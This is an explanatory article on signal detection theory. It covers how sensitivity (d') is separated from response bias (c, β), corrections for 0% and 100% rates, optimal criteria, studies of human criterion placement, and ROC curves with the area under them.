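# Signal detection theory and the separation of sensitivity from response bias

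## What problem does signal detection theory solve?

Signal detection theory is a framework for analysing decisions that rest on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded, whether a face is familiar or whether a scan shows a tumour. It grew out of statistics and wartime work on radar, and it entered psychology in the early 1950s. The theory splits an observer's performance into two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well the observer can tell two states of the world apart. *Response bias* is the observer's tendency to give one answer over the other, whatever the cause of that tendency. "Observer" covers whatever makes the judgment: a person, an animal, an instrument or an AI model. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of sick patients whom a test correctly flags.)

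A memory test shows why sensitivity needs to be separated from response bias. A participant studies photographs of 25 faces. A psychologist later shows the same 25 faces one at a time and asks whether each was on the list. The participant says "yes" every time. The score is perfect, but the participant may remember all the faces or, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, may have complete amnesia and a habit of saying "yes". Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, described a hearing test with the same flaw, in which a weak sound comes on every trial. A listener who knows this can press the "yes" button every time, and the experimenter cannot tell which sounds the listener heard.

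The remedy is to mix in trials on which the right answer is "no". The psychologist adds 25 faces that were not on the list, or leaves the sound off on half the trials. Psychologists call this the yes/no task. One state of the world is the signal (sound present, face studied) and the other is noise (sound absent, face new). A "yes" to a signal is a hit and a "no" to it is a miss. A "yes" to noise is a false alarm and a "no" to it is a correct rejection. The encyclopedia gives results for two imaginary participants:

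| Outcome | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (old faces, "yes") | 84% | 98% |
| Misses (old faces, "no") | 16% | 2% |
| False alarms (new faces, "yes") | 16% | 50% |
| Correct rejections (new faces, "no") | 84% | 50% |

B has the better memory if judged by hit rate, but B also claims to recognise half of the faces that were never on the list. If the psychologist averages the percentages correct for old and new faces, A comes out ahead, 84% to 74%. By the standard signal detection calculation, their memories separate old faces from new ones equally well, and B says "yes" on weaker evidence.

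Only two of the four figures in each column are independent, because the hits determine the misses and the false alarms determine the correct rejections. Any single score that a researcher calculates from those two figures relies on an assumption about how the participant got from memory to answer. This is true even of percent correct, which looks free of theory.

### Evidence and criterion

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of a foggy night to explain the assumptions behind the calculation. Someone looking down a street hears what may be footsteps, catches a faint smell of perfume and half sees an outline. In the theory, the brain combines these cues into a single number, called the evidence variable, which represents the strength of the evidence that a person is there. It is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next even when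 the facts stay the same, because the fog thickens and thins, people differ in sound and shape, and nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli. So an empty street will sometimes produce stronger evidence than an occupied one.

The observer turns this graded quantity into a yes or no by using a criterion, a level of evidence above which the answer is "yes". In the face test, the evidence is the strength of the memory that a face evokes. Some new faces feel familiar by chance, and some old ones barely feel familiar, perhaps because the participant was not paying attention when they appeared. No single criterion is correct. A sets it midway between the familiarity of the typical new face and that of the typical old one. B sets it lower, at the familiarity of the typical new face, and so answers "yes" to half of the new faces.

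Where the observer should set the criterion depends on expectations and stakes. Someone waiting on Landy's street for a friend needs only a slight hint to conclude that the friend has come, but the same hint should not be enough on a road that few people use. For airport baggage screeners, the two considerations conflict. A false alarm annoys a passenger and requires a second search, while a miss could let a bomb onto a plane, which argues for a low criterion. But bombs are also extremely rare, which argues for a high one. Galanter makes a similar point with money. Paying a listener well for hits and fining false alarms lightly should make "yes" answers more common whether or not the sound is there, even though the listener hears no better than before.

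### Noisy sensations and the sensory threshold

The idea that perception is noisy is much older than signal detection theory. In the early 1800s Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that repeated measurements of one physical quantity scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped pattern. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), applied this idea to sensation in 1860. Someone who holds a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other will usually feel that the 20-gram weight is heavier, but will occasionally feel the reverse. Fechner treated each feeling of heaviness as a true value plus a random error. On this account, a person who picks the lighter weight as the heavier one does so because it felt heavier that time, not because they guessed.

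This gave Fechner a way to measure the distance between two average feelings, which nobody can observe directly. How often people make such mistakes depends on that distance relative to the feelings' scatter, so an experimenter can count the mistakes and work back to the distance. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone saw that the method needs no physical scale. For example, the share of people who prefer one brand to another gives a psychological distance between the brands.

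Until the 1950s, psychologists believed that detecting a single faint stimulus depended on a sensory threshold. They thought that a stimulus below the threshold had no effect and that the observer perceived anything above it. According to the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, Fechner designed the classical methods of psychophysics to find this threshold.

False alarms are hard to explain on that view. Without a stimulus, nothing can cross the threshold, so an observer who says "yes" must have misunderstood the instructions, or be pretending or guessing. Experimenters therefore included catch trials, on which the stimulus was missing or misleading, to identify observers who were confused or dishonest. Galanter calls these trials "primarily defensive". They helped experimenters select data worth analysing, and experimenters continued to treat the reports that passed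 as direct evidence of the observer's state of mind.

The other response was to correct the hit rate for guessing. The correction assumes that when nothing crosses the threshold, the observer guesses "yes" a fixed share of the time, and that this share equals the false-alarm rate. Participant B in the table above says "yes" to half of the new faces, so B must guess "yes" on half of the faces that evoke no memory. B's hit rate of 98% then implies that B truly recognises 96% of the old faces and guesses on the remaining 4%. The same arithmetic gives A a true recognition rate of about 81%. By this measure B has clearly the better memory, whereas A scored higher on percent correct and the two were equal under signal detection theory. The correction is valid only if the threshold model is right, and later experiments gave evidence against that model.

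Some psychologists had doubts before then. Galanter cites experiments by Irwin and Preston in 1937 and by Verplanck, Cotton and Collier in 1953, which found effects in such judgments that depended on the responses themselves. Researchers mainly concluded that a person's judgment depends only loosely on the stimulus. They attributed the rest to "response bias", a broad label that covered motives, attitudes and personality, and they had no agreed way of measuring it separately.

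### Radar and the Michigan group

Engineers had met another form of the problem in radar. An operator watching a noisy screen must decide whether a blip is an aircraft, and either kind of error can do harm. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, think the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" came from similar wartime decisions, such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine.

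Statisticians had already worked out much of the logic. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two errors in testing a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that no signal is present, rejecting it when it is true corresponds to a false alarm, and accepting it when it is false corresponds to a miss. With the same data, a stricter test makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, so the choice of cut-off depends partly on how bad each error would be.

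These strands came together at about the same time at MIT and in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to a 2021 history in Acoustics Today, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. John Swets, a new assistant professor, and David Green, a graduate student, helped extend Tanner's work into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate sensory stimuli.

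Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, posed the problem in terms of electronics. An observer receives a voltage that varies over a set interval and must decide whether its source is noise or signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out. Statistical decision theory supplies the general form of the answer. The observer divides the probability of the observation if a signal were present by its probability under noise alone, and says "yes" when this ratio is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how common signals are and on the value of each of the four outcomes.

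The same reasoning works when the receiver is a person. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied it to people trying to see a light signal against a uniform light background. In a companion paper that year, *The human use of information*, they reported two experiments with observers who knew exactly what the signal would be. These observers tended toward the behaviour that brings the largest expected gain, which Tanner and Swets defined as the best possible. If people do behave this way, a theory of seeing has to include what the observer stands to win or lose by each answer, as well as what reaches the eye.

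### Sensations without a stimulus

How much of this was new in 1954 is debatable. Link's *Rediscovering the Past* (1994) credits Fechner with founding psychological detection theory and treats response bias as a later embellishment. Ashby and Wenger agree with Link that even the task of saying whether a stimulus is present goes back at least to Fechner. In their account, the theory emerged from two propositions, that a sensation may combine a fixed value with random error and that a person can experience a stimulus when it is absent. For the second, they draw on a 2020 history of the theory by the psychologist John Wixted. Their example, from the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, is that pressure on the eye makes a person see patterns of light in a dark room.

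Accepting this second proposition was arguably the decisive step. If noise never produced a sensation, any sensation would prove that a stimulus was present. An honest observer would have nothing to decide and would answer "yes" after a sensation and "no" otherwise. A "yes" on a catch trial could only be a guess or a mistake about the task, so subtracting it would make sense.

Now suppose that noise does produce sensations, some weak and some strong. *Contrast discrimination*, a paper on vision, calls them "faint hallucinations" and notes that they can be more intense than the sensations that a real stimulus causes. An observer who has a sensation of middling strength can't tell from the sensation alone whether noise or a stimulus caused it. Saying "yes" to every sensation would produce a false alarm on nearly every noise trial, so the observer has to require some minimum strength. The sensation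 doesn't determine this minimum, so the observer must choose it, and can choose differently when the stakes or the odds change. This movable criterion is part of the decision process, whereas psychologists had regarded the old threshold as a feature of the sense organs.

Link's account seems to give the later work too little credit on this point. In Fechner's comparison of two weights, the observer only says which feels heavier and needs no criterion. Once the observer must say "yes" or "no" to one stimulus at a time, noise in the sensations is no longer enough to explain the answers. The theory also needs a rule for responding, which can vary while the sensations stay the same.

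The experimenter cannot see the observer's sensations or decision rule. Green wrote in 2020 that, in the psychophysics he had helped to change, "the only objective fact was the observer's response on that particular trial." Each response depends on both the evidence and the rule, so the experimenter must estimate two quantities from one kind of observation. A hit rate of 84% could come from an observer with keen hearing who demands strong evidence or from one with poor hearing who demands little. Noise trials supply a second figure, the false-alarm rate. The two rates are just enough to determine the two unknowns, but as Ashby and Wenger acknowledge, the model can fit any pair of rates perfectly, so those data cannot test it.

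## How are sensitivity and bias calculated?

The calculation assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, over many noise trials, and a second bell curve, further to the right, over many signal trials. The most common version of the theory also assumes that both curves have the same spread, which is often untrue. Nobody can observe the evidence directly, so its units are arbitrary. Landy points out that shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the response rates the model predicts. The convenient choice is to set each curve's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to 1 and to put zero midway between the two peaks.

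On this scale, d' (read "d-prime") is the distance between the peak of the noise curve, at −d'/2, and the peak of the signal curve, at +d'/2. The criterion's position is called c. If c is zero, the observer is equally ready to give either answer. A positive c means fewer "yes" answers, and a negative c means more.

### From response rates to d' and c

The hit rate is the share of the signal curve that lies above c. We calculate it with the function Φ (the Greek letter phi), which gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Half the curve lies to the left of its peak, so Φ(0) = 0.5. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the peak, so Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and, by symmetry, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16.

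The same symmetry means that if a curve peaks k standard deviations above the criterion, the share of it above the criterion is Φ(k). The signal curve peaks d'/2 − c above the criterion, and the noise curve peaks −d'/2 − c above it (usually a negative number, because the noise peak is usually below the criterion). Therefore:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

An experimenter has the opposite problem, because the rates are known and d' and c are not. The inverse of Φ, written z, turns a share of the curve back into a position. For example, z(0.5) = 0, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give z(0.05) = −1.64. Ordinary spreadsheets include the function. Writing H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and applying z to both sides of each equation, gives:

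z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d':

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Published values of c follow different conventions. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. Landy measures the criterion from the noise peak, which makes the value larger by d'/2.

The two participants in the face test now look like this:

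| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Percent correct | 84% | 74% |
| z(H) | 0.99 | 2.05 |
| z(F) | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| d' | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| c | 0.00 | −1.03 |

Both have a d' of about 2, and the small difference between them comes from rounding. B's criterion lies about one standard deviation below the midpoint, which accounts for the whole ten-point difference in percent correct. If B moved the criterion to the midpoint, B would score about 85% without remembering the faces any better.

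If c is 0 and there are equal numbers of signal and noise trials, the observer's proportion of correct responses is Φ(d'/2). That is 50% when d' is 0, 69% when it is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3. A negative d' usually comes from chance variation in a small sample or from an observer who has mixed up the two responses.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test the model, but Ashby and Wenger defend it by citing its record in thousands of applications. Making a signal stronger mostly changes d' and has little effect on the criterion, while changing the rewards and penalties mostly shifts the criterion and has little effect on d'. Either change would alter percent correct, so a researcher cannot tell from percent correct which one happened.

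Quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias rather than a loss of sensitivity, and remedies for bias would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas fail when an observer gets every signal trial right or never gives a false alarm. No finite point on a bell curve has the whole curve to its left, so z(1) is infinite, and z(0) is minus infinity. With 25 faces of each kind, this can easily happen by luck, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the participant would never miss a face.

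A common remedy is the log-linear correction. The researcher adds half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), which raises the totals of signal and noise trials by one each. Suppose a participant says "yes" to all 25 old faces and to 10 of the 25 new ones. The corrected hit rate is 25.5/26, or 0.98, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 10.5/26, or 0.40. These give a d' of 2.3 and a c of −0.9. A participant who says "yes" to all 50 faces has a corrected rate of 25.5/26 for both hits and false alarms, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of about −2.1.

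An older rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 0.5/n and 1 − 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared this rule with the log-linear correction by simulating observers whose true d' was known, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of settings. The log-linear correction usually gave estimates closer to the true d'. Its average estimate was always too low, whereas the older rule's could be too low or too high. For a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the older rule gave 3.12 on average and the log-linear correction gave 2.98.

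Neither rule can make up for a poor experiment. When Hautus simulated an observer with a d' of 1 who gave false alarms on 95% of noise trials, the older rule produced an average estimate of only 0.56 from 100 trials. Some researchers avoid corrections for this reason. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) dropped the undefined values instead, and found much the same pattern when they reran the analysis with the correction.

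### The best criterion

c describes the criterion an observer uses. The theory also gives the criterion an observer should use to maximize average gain. An observer who uses this criterion is called an ideal observer.

Suppose the evidence on one trial has strength x. If a signal is there, answering "yes" rather than "no" earns the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If there is only noise, it forgoes the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. So "yes" is the better answer when

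P(signal given x) × (value of hit + cost of miss) > P(noise given x) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

The observer does not start with the probability of a signal given the evidence. Bayes' rule supplies it: the odds of a signal after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the signal curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve there. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging, the observer should say "yes" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a number called β:

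β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

It remains to turn β into a position on the evidence scale. The height of a bell curve falls off as e^(−distance²/2), where distance is measured from the peak. Dividing the height of the signal curve at x by that of the noise curve cancels the squared terms and leaves e^(d'x). This exceeds β when x exceeds ln β / d', where ln is the natural logarithm. Hence:

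best c = ln β / d'

In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, an observer has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085, which gives a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5. At that criterion, the signal curve has a height of 0.1295 and the noise curve has a height of 0.3521. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.37, and its natural logarithm is −1, which equals d' times c, as expected. If both kinds of error were equally bad, this criterion would be the best one when signals occurred on about 73% of trials.

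Now take signals that come on 20% of trials, with equal rewards for the two correct answers and equal penalties for the two errors. The payoff terms cancel, and β is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The best criterion depends on how well the observer can tell signal from noise:

| | d' = 2 | d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best c | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Hit rate at best c | 62% | 19% |
| False-alarm rate at best c | 5% | 3% |
| Percent correct at best c | 89% | 81% |
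| Percent correct at c = 0 | 84% | 69% |

The observer with a d' of 1 misses four signals in five but is still as accurate as the evidence allows. Never saying "yes" would be right 80% of the time, and acting on evidence this weak barely improves on that. Both observers follow the same rule, which is to say "yes" once a signal is more likely than not. The observer with the weaker evidence needs a more extreme value before that is true, so a researcher who saw only the hit rate of 19% and the high criterion might well mistake this observer for a timid one.

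Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, argue that psychologists often overlook this link because they think of sensitivity and bias as independent. Their example is walking barefoot across a cluttered room. When the lights dim, people slow down and start treating doubtful shapes as obstacles because they are less able to tell clutter from clear floor, even though the number of obstacles and the pain of stepping on one haven't changed.

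The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups. If patients with some disorder have lower sensitivity than healthy volunteers and a more extreme criterion, the criterion may be a sensible adjustment to the lower sensitivity rather than a second impairment. Conversely, patients with low sensitivity and an ordinary criterion may have two impairments, because they have failed to adjust their criterion.

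For this reason, it matters whether a researcher reports bias as c or as β. Stanislaw and Todorov say that β was historically more popular, but that many authors now prefer c, partly because a change in d' does not affect it. This is true of c as a position on the scale, but an observer who keeps to the best rule while d' changes will hold β steady and move c. Two observers with equal values of c may therefore differ in how willing they are to say "yes" at given odds.

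### Payoffs and accuracy

Because β is a product, its logarithm is a sum, so the effects of base rates and payoffs on the best criterion add together and can cancel out. If one bag in 1,000 held a bomb, and the stakes were 1,000 times as high for a bag with a bomb as for a harmless one, a baggage screener's best criterion would be almost exactly neutral.

When only the base rate shifts the best criterion away from neutral, the same criterion maximizes both average payoff and accuracy. With unequal payoffs, the two goals conflict. In Lynn and Barrett's example, signal and noise trials are equally common and d' is 2. Each correct answer earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 15 and a miss loses 1. The optimal β is therefore 25/11, or about 2.3, and the best c is about 0.4. An observer who keeps c at 0 is right 84% of the time and averages 7.1 points a trial. Moving c to 0.4 lowers accuracy to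 82% but raises the average to 7.5 points.

The conflict also appeared in people. Lynn and Barrett reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged emotion in faces over 178 trials and tried to earn as many points as possible. Among the 67 participants who were penalised heavily for misses, those who said "yes" more readily earned more points but made more mistakes. Percent correct was a poor guide to their earnings. Its correlation with points earned, after controlling for sensitivity, was slightly negative (−0.17) and could have been due to chance.

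### How close people come to the optimum

Tanner and Swets reported in 1954 that their observers tended toward the best criterion. Later work has mostly found that when signals become rarer or payoffs unequal, people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "conservatism", which is confusing because they also call any high criterion "conservative". Here it means staying too close to neutral, whether the best criterion is higher or lower.

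In a 2026 experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 319 people recruited online two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85. Participants said which had more. In some conditions, a cue stated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. In both cases the optimal β is 3, so the best criterion is ln 3 / d' from neutral. Participants shifted their criteria less than this under every biased cue, and they shifted them less for reward cues than for likelihood cues.

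In the likelihood conditions, the cues indicated odds of three to one but were right on only 66% of trials, or about two to one. A participant who noticed would have been correct to shift their criterion less. Zheng and colleagues think this made little difference, because criteria were the same in the first and second halves of the experiment. The reward cues were accurate, yet the shortfall in criterion shift was if anything larger with them. Lynn and Barrett likewise note that people adapt to base rates more easily than to payoffs.

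People also seem to adjust for their own sensitivity, though not enough. In Lynn and Barrett's reanalysis, participants with lower d' adopted more extreme criteria, as the formula predicts. The correlation was weak (absolute value 0.26) in the group for whom misses were heavily penalised and moderate (0.48) among 75 participants for whom signals were rare. Other researchers have attributed such correlations to measurement artefacts. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) compared participants' criteria with the optimal ones at several levels of image contrast. The criteria fell further from the optimum as the images became fainter, and autistic participants did no worse than the comparison group.

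Observers may shift their criterion too little partly because doing so barely lowers their accuracy. In the example with signals on 20% of trials, an observer who moves only halfway to the best criterion loses about one percentage point of accuracy if d' is 2 and two points if d' is 1. Someone learning by trial and error would struggle to notice a loss that small.

But people fall short of the best criterion even when the consequences of an error are clear. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) describes memory tests in which participants had little or nothing to remember and one kind of error had serious consequences. Their best strategy was to ignore the weak evidence and avoid the risky answer. Participants still made the critical error at least 25% of the time on average, even when they were reprimanded after each one, and losing their own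 money for these errors did not help much. In one version they had studied nothing beforehand, yet most still relied partly on information they knew to be worthless. The paper's proposed explanation is that people trust whatever evidence is in front of them too much to fall back on a simple rule.

Others think the error lies in the inputs to the calculation. People may treat a rare event as more common than it is. With a d' of 2, an observer who acts as if a 20% chance were 30% would use a β of 2.3 rather than 4, and so set c at 0.42 instead of 0.69. People may also weigh rewards out of proportion to their size, so that three points do not feel three times as good as one. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, varied the probabilities and rewards in a detection task played for money. Participants shifted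 their criteria too little to maximise their winnings, and a model with subjective probabilities and values predicted the shifts best.

Distorted probabilities cannot fully explain the shortfall, though. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019) compared two tasks with the same stimuli and the same changing base rates. In one, participants chose between two categories, and in the other they set the criterion directly. If misjudging the probabilities or the shape of the curves were the only cause, they should have fallen equally short in both tasks, but they fell further short when they only chose between categories. One possible reason is probability matching, in which a person who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right gives it 80% of the time, even though always giving it would be right more often.

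Another possibility is that the benchmark is wrong. Landy cites a 1991 proposal by Maloney and Thomas that observers place their criteria optimally, but that the noise in their evidence isn't normally distributed. The formula ln β / d' would then give the wrong optimum, and optimal behaviour would look like a mistake. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether this is true. The prediction that base rates and payoffs have additive effects is easier to test, and Landy reports data that contradict it.

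Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed this literature in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* and listed badly placed criteria among eight kinds of departure from the ideal. They acknowledge that many other studies find people performing close to an ideal observer. They think researchers should build detailed observer models that explain behaviour across many tasks, instead of asking whether behaviour is optimal.

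## What does an ROC curve show?

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe an observer at a single criterion. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, describes the same observer at every criterion. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and each criterion supplies one point. For an observer with a d' of 2, the equations for the two rates give these points:

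| Criterion c | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 98% |
| −2 | 84% | 99.9% |

With a c of 2, the observer almost never says "yes", and the point lies near the bottom left corner. As the criterion falls, both rates rise and the points trace an arc to the top right corner, where the observer says "yes" to everything. In the face test, Participant A's result is the point at c = 0 and Participant B's is very close to the point at c = −1, so both lie on practically the same curve. A larger d' gives a curve that bows further towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0. If d' is 0, the two rates are equal at every criterion and the curve is a straight diagonal.

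The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at the corresponding criterion. Lowering the criterion slightly adds "yes" answers on the trials whose evidence lay just below it. The extra hits are proportional to the height of the signal distribution at that level, and the extra false alarms to the height of the noise distribution, so the slope is the ratio of the two heights. An observer earns the most on average where the slope equals β. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, put the slopes at the thresholds people use in practice between about 5, which is fairly strict, and 1/5, which is lenient.

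### Three ways to collect the points

The most direct method is to make the observer move the criterion by changing the payoffs or the share of signal trials from one block of trials to the next. Each block yields one point. This takes many trials, and because people shift their criterion less than they should, the points may bunch together. The method also assumes that sensitivity stays the same from block to block. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, explains that this assumption could fail because an observer who encounters the signal often may get a clearer idea of what it is like, and so discriminate better in the blocks that encourage a low criterion.

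Confidence ratings are quicker. The observer rates each trial on a scale, and the researcher treats every step of the scale as a possible criterion. Suppose a participant rates 100 old and 100 new faces:

| Rating | Old faces | New faces | Hit rate if "yes" means this rating or higher | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it is old | 50 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Probably old | 34 | 14 | 84% | 16% |
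| Probably new | 14 | 34 | 98% | 50% |
| Sure it is new | 2 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

One set of trials has produced three useful points, one fewer than the number of ratings, because the last row always gives 100% for both rates. The first ROC curves obtained this way came from nearly 1,200 observations, in which four observers used a six-category scale to rate whether a spot of light had flashed. The method assumes that higher reported confidence reflects stronger evidence, and that the cut-offs between ratings resemble the criteria the person would use when answering "yes" or "no".

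The third method needs no cooperation from an observer. Many diagnostic systems already produce a number, such as the pressure in an eye, a forecaster's probability of rain or a statistical estimate of the chance that a prisoner will turn violent. The researcher picks a series of cut-offs, counts how many positive and negative cases exceed each one, and plots the results. The evidence is recorded here, whereas in the face test it was hypothetical. But the curve shows only how well the score separates the two groups, and not, for example, the eye pressure at which a doctor decides to treat.

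### Slopes on transformed axes

It is hard to judge by eye whether a bent curve has the shape the theory predicts. Researchers therefore often plot z(H) against z(F), using the same transformation as in the formula for d'. If both evidence distributions are normal, this z-ROC is a straight line. To see why, put zero at the peak of the noise distribution and call its standard deviation σn. The signal distribution peaks at m and has a standard deviation of σs. For a criterion at x:

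z(F) = −x / σn

z(H) = (m − x) / σs

The first equation gives x = −σn × z(F). Putting that into the second gives:

z(H) = m/σs + (σn/σs) × z(F)

The slope of the line is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. If the two are equal, the slope is 1 and the line crosses the vertical axis at d'. A slope of 0.7 means the evidence varies about 1.4 times as much on signal trials as on noise trials.

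When the slope isn't 1, the formula for d' gives different answers at different points on one curve. A companion paper, *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986), gives an example in which the calculated d' falls from about 2.7 at the strict end to about 1.3 at the lenient end. Two people on that curve could have identical evidence, yet a researcher with one point from each might conclude that one was twice as sensitive as the other. Some measures, such as d_a, allow for unequal spreads.

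Swets's survey of ROC curves from psychology and several practical fields suggests that this is a common problem. Straight lines fitted the z-ROCs well, and their slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. The area under the curve, explained below, measures how well each method separated the two states:

| Task | Slope | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding brain lesions on CT scans | 0.61 | 0.97 |
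| Finding brain lesions on radionuclide scans | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Spotting abnormal cervical cells | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Forecasting rain in Chicago | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Forecasting tornadoes | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Forecasting low temperatures near Albuquerque | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Predicting success in four Navy schools | 0.86–0.96 | 0.66–0.72 |

The slopes for the light flashes were 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89, and those for remembering words were about 0.7.

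Swets offered a partial explanation. A signal that adds the same amount to the noise every time leaves the spread unchanged, so the slope is 1. If the signal varies, it increases the spread and the slope falls below 1. Document searches, by contrast, typically have slopes between 1.0 and 1.3, perhaps because the few relevant documents resemble one another more than the many irrelevant ones do. But this doesn't explain why the slopes for brain lesions and cervical cells fall on opposite sides of 1, or why memory for smells has a slope near 1 when memory for words does not. Swets concluded that nobody could yet predict the slope, so anyone who wants to set the best criterion for a real task needs to measure the curve.

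Swets selected psychological and medical data with little random variation for the survey and judged many of the fits by eye. Still, the straight lines count against threshold models, which predict straight lines on the ordinary axes and bent ones on the z axes. The straight lines do not prove that the evidence is normally distributed, because stretching the evidence scale without changing the order of the trials leaves every hit and false-alarm rate unchanged. Very different pairs of distributions can therefore produce the same ROC curve.

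### The area under the curve

The usual one-number summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, or AUC, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen signal trial produces stronger evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. This is true whatever the shape of the distributions.

1. Pick a noise trial at random and call the strength of its evidence y. The chance that a random signal trial beats it is the share of signal trials with evidence above y. That share is the hit rate of an observer whose criterion is at y.
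2. The overall chance that signal beats noise is therefore the average of these hit rates over all noise trials.
3. Now cut the area under the ROC curve into thin vertical strips. Each strip corresponds to lowering the criterion by a tiny amount, to y. The strip's height is the hit rate at y. Its width is the resulting increase in the false-alarm rate, which is the share of noise trials whose evidence lies in that tiny interval.
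4. Adding up height times width gives each hit rate multiplied by the share of noise trials to which it applies. This is the same average as in step 2.

A tie counts as half a win. In the rating example above, an old face gets a higher rating than a new one in 84.6% of all pairs, and they tie in 11.5%, so the AUC is 0.903. The area under the straight lines joining the points on the graph is the same. The area under the smooth curve through those points is 0.921, so a coarse rating scale makes the AUC somewhat too low.

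The theorem also connects the curve to two-alternative forced choice, in which the observer gets one signal and one noise stimulus and must say which is the signal. An observer who always picks the stimulus with the stronger evidence is right whenever that stimulus is the signal, so the proportion correct equals the AUC. A radiologist whose AUC is 0.75 would pick out the diseased scan from a pair 75% of the time. The task involves no criterion for saying "yes", although a habit of favouring the left-hand or the first stimulus could still lower the score.

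For normal distributions with equal spread, the area follows from d'. The signal's evidence minus the noise's evidence is d' on average. Each has a variance of 1, so if they are independent the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is:

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

The area under the ROC curve equals the proportion of correct answers an unbiased observer would give in a two-alternative forced-choice task. It is 0.76 for a d' of 1 and 0.92 for a d' of 2. In a yes/no task where signals are as common as noise, an observer with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion is right on only 84% of trials. Forced choice is easier because each trial supplies two pieces of evidence. A researcher who compares percentages correct from the two tasks without allowing for this difference in difficulty would wrongly infer a difference in ability.

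### What the area leaves out

AUC summarises performance across all possible criteria, so it does not show which one is in use. Participants A and B have the same AUC, although B gives far more false alarms. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system with a high AUC can still set the threshold badly.

Two curves with the same area can also cross. For example, one observer has equal spreads and a d' of 2. A second observer's evidence has twice the standard deviation on signal trials as on noise trials (a slope of 0.5), and the signal distribution peaks 3.16 noise standard deviations above the noise peak. Both observers have an AUC of 0.92. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detects 37% of signals and the second 66%. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and at 50% the first detects 98% and the second 94%. Which observer is better depends on how many false alarms the user can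 accept.

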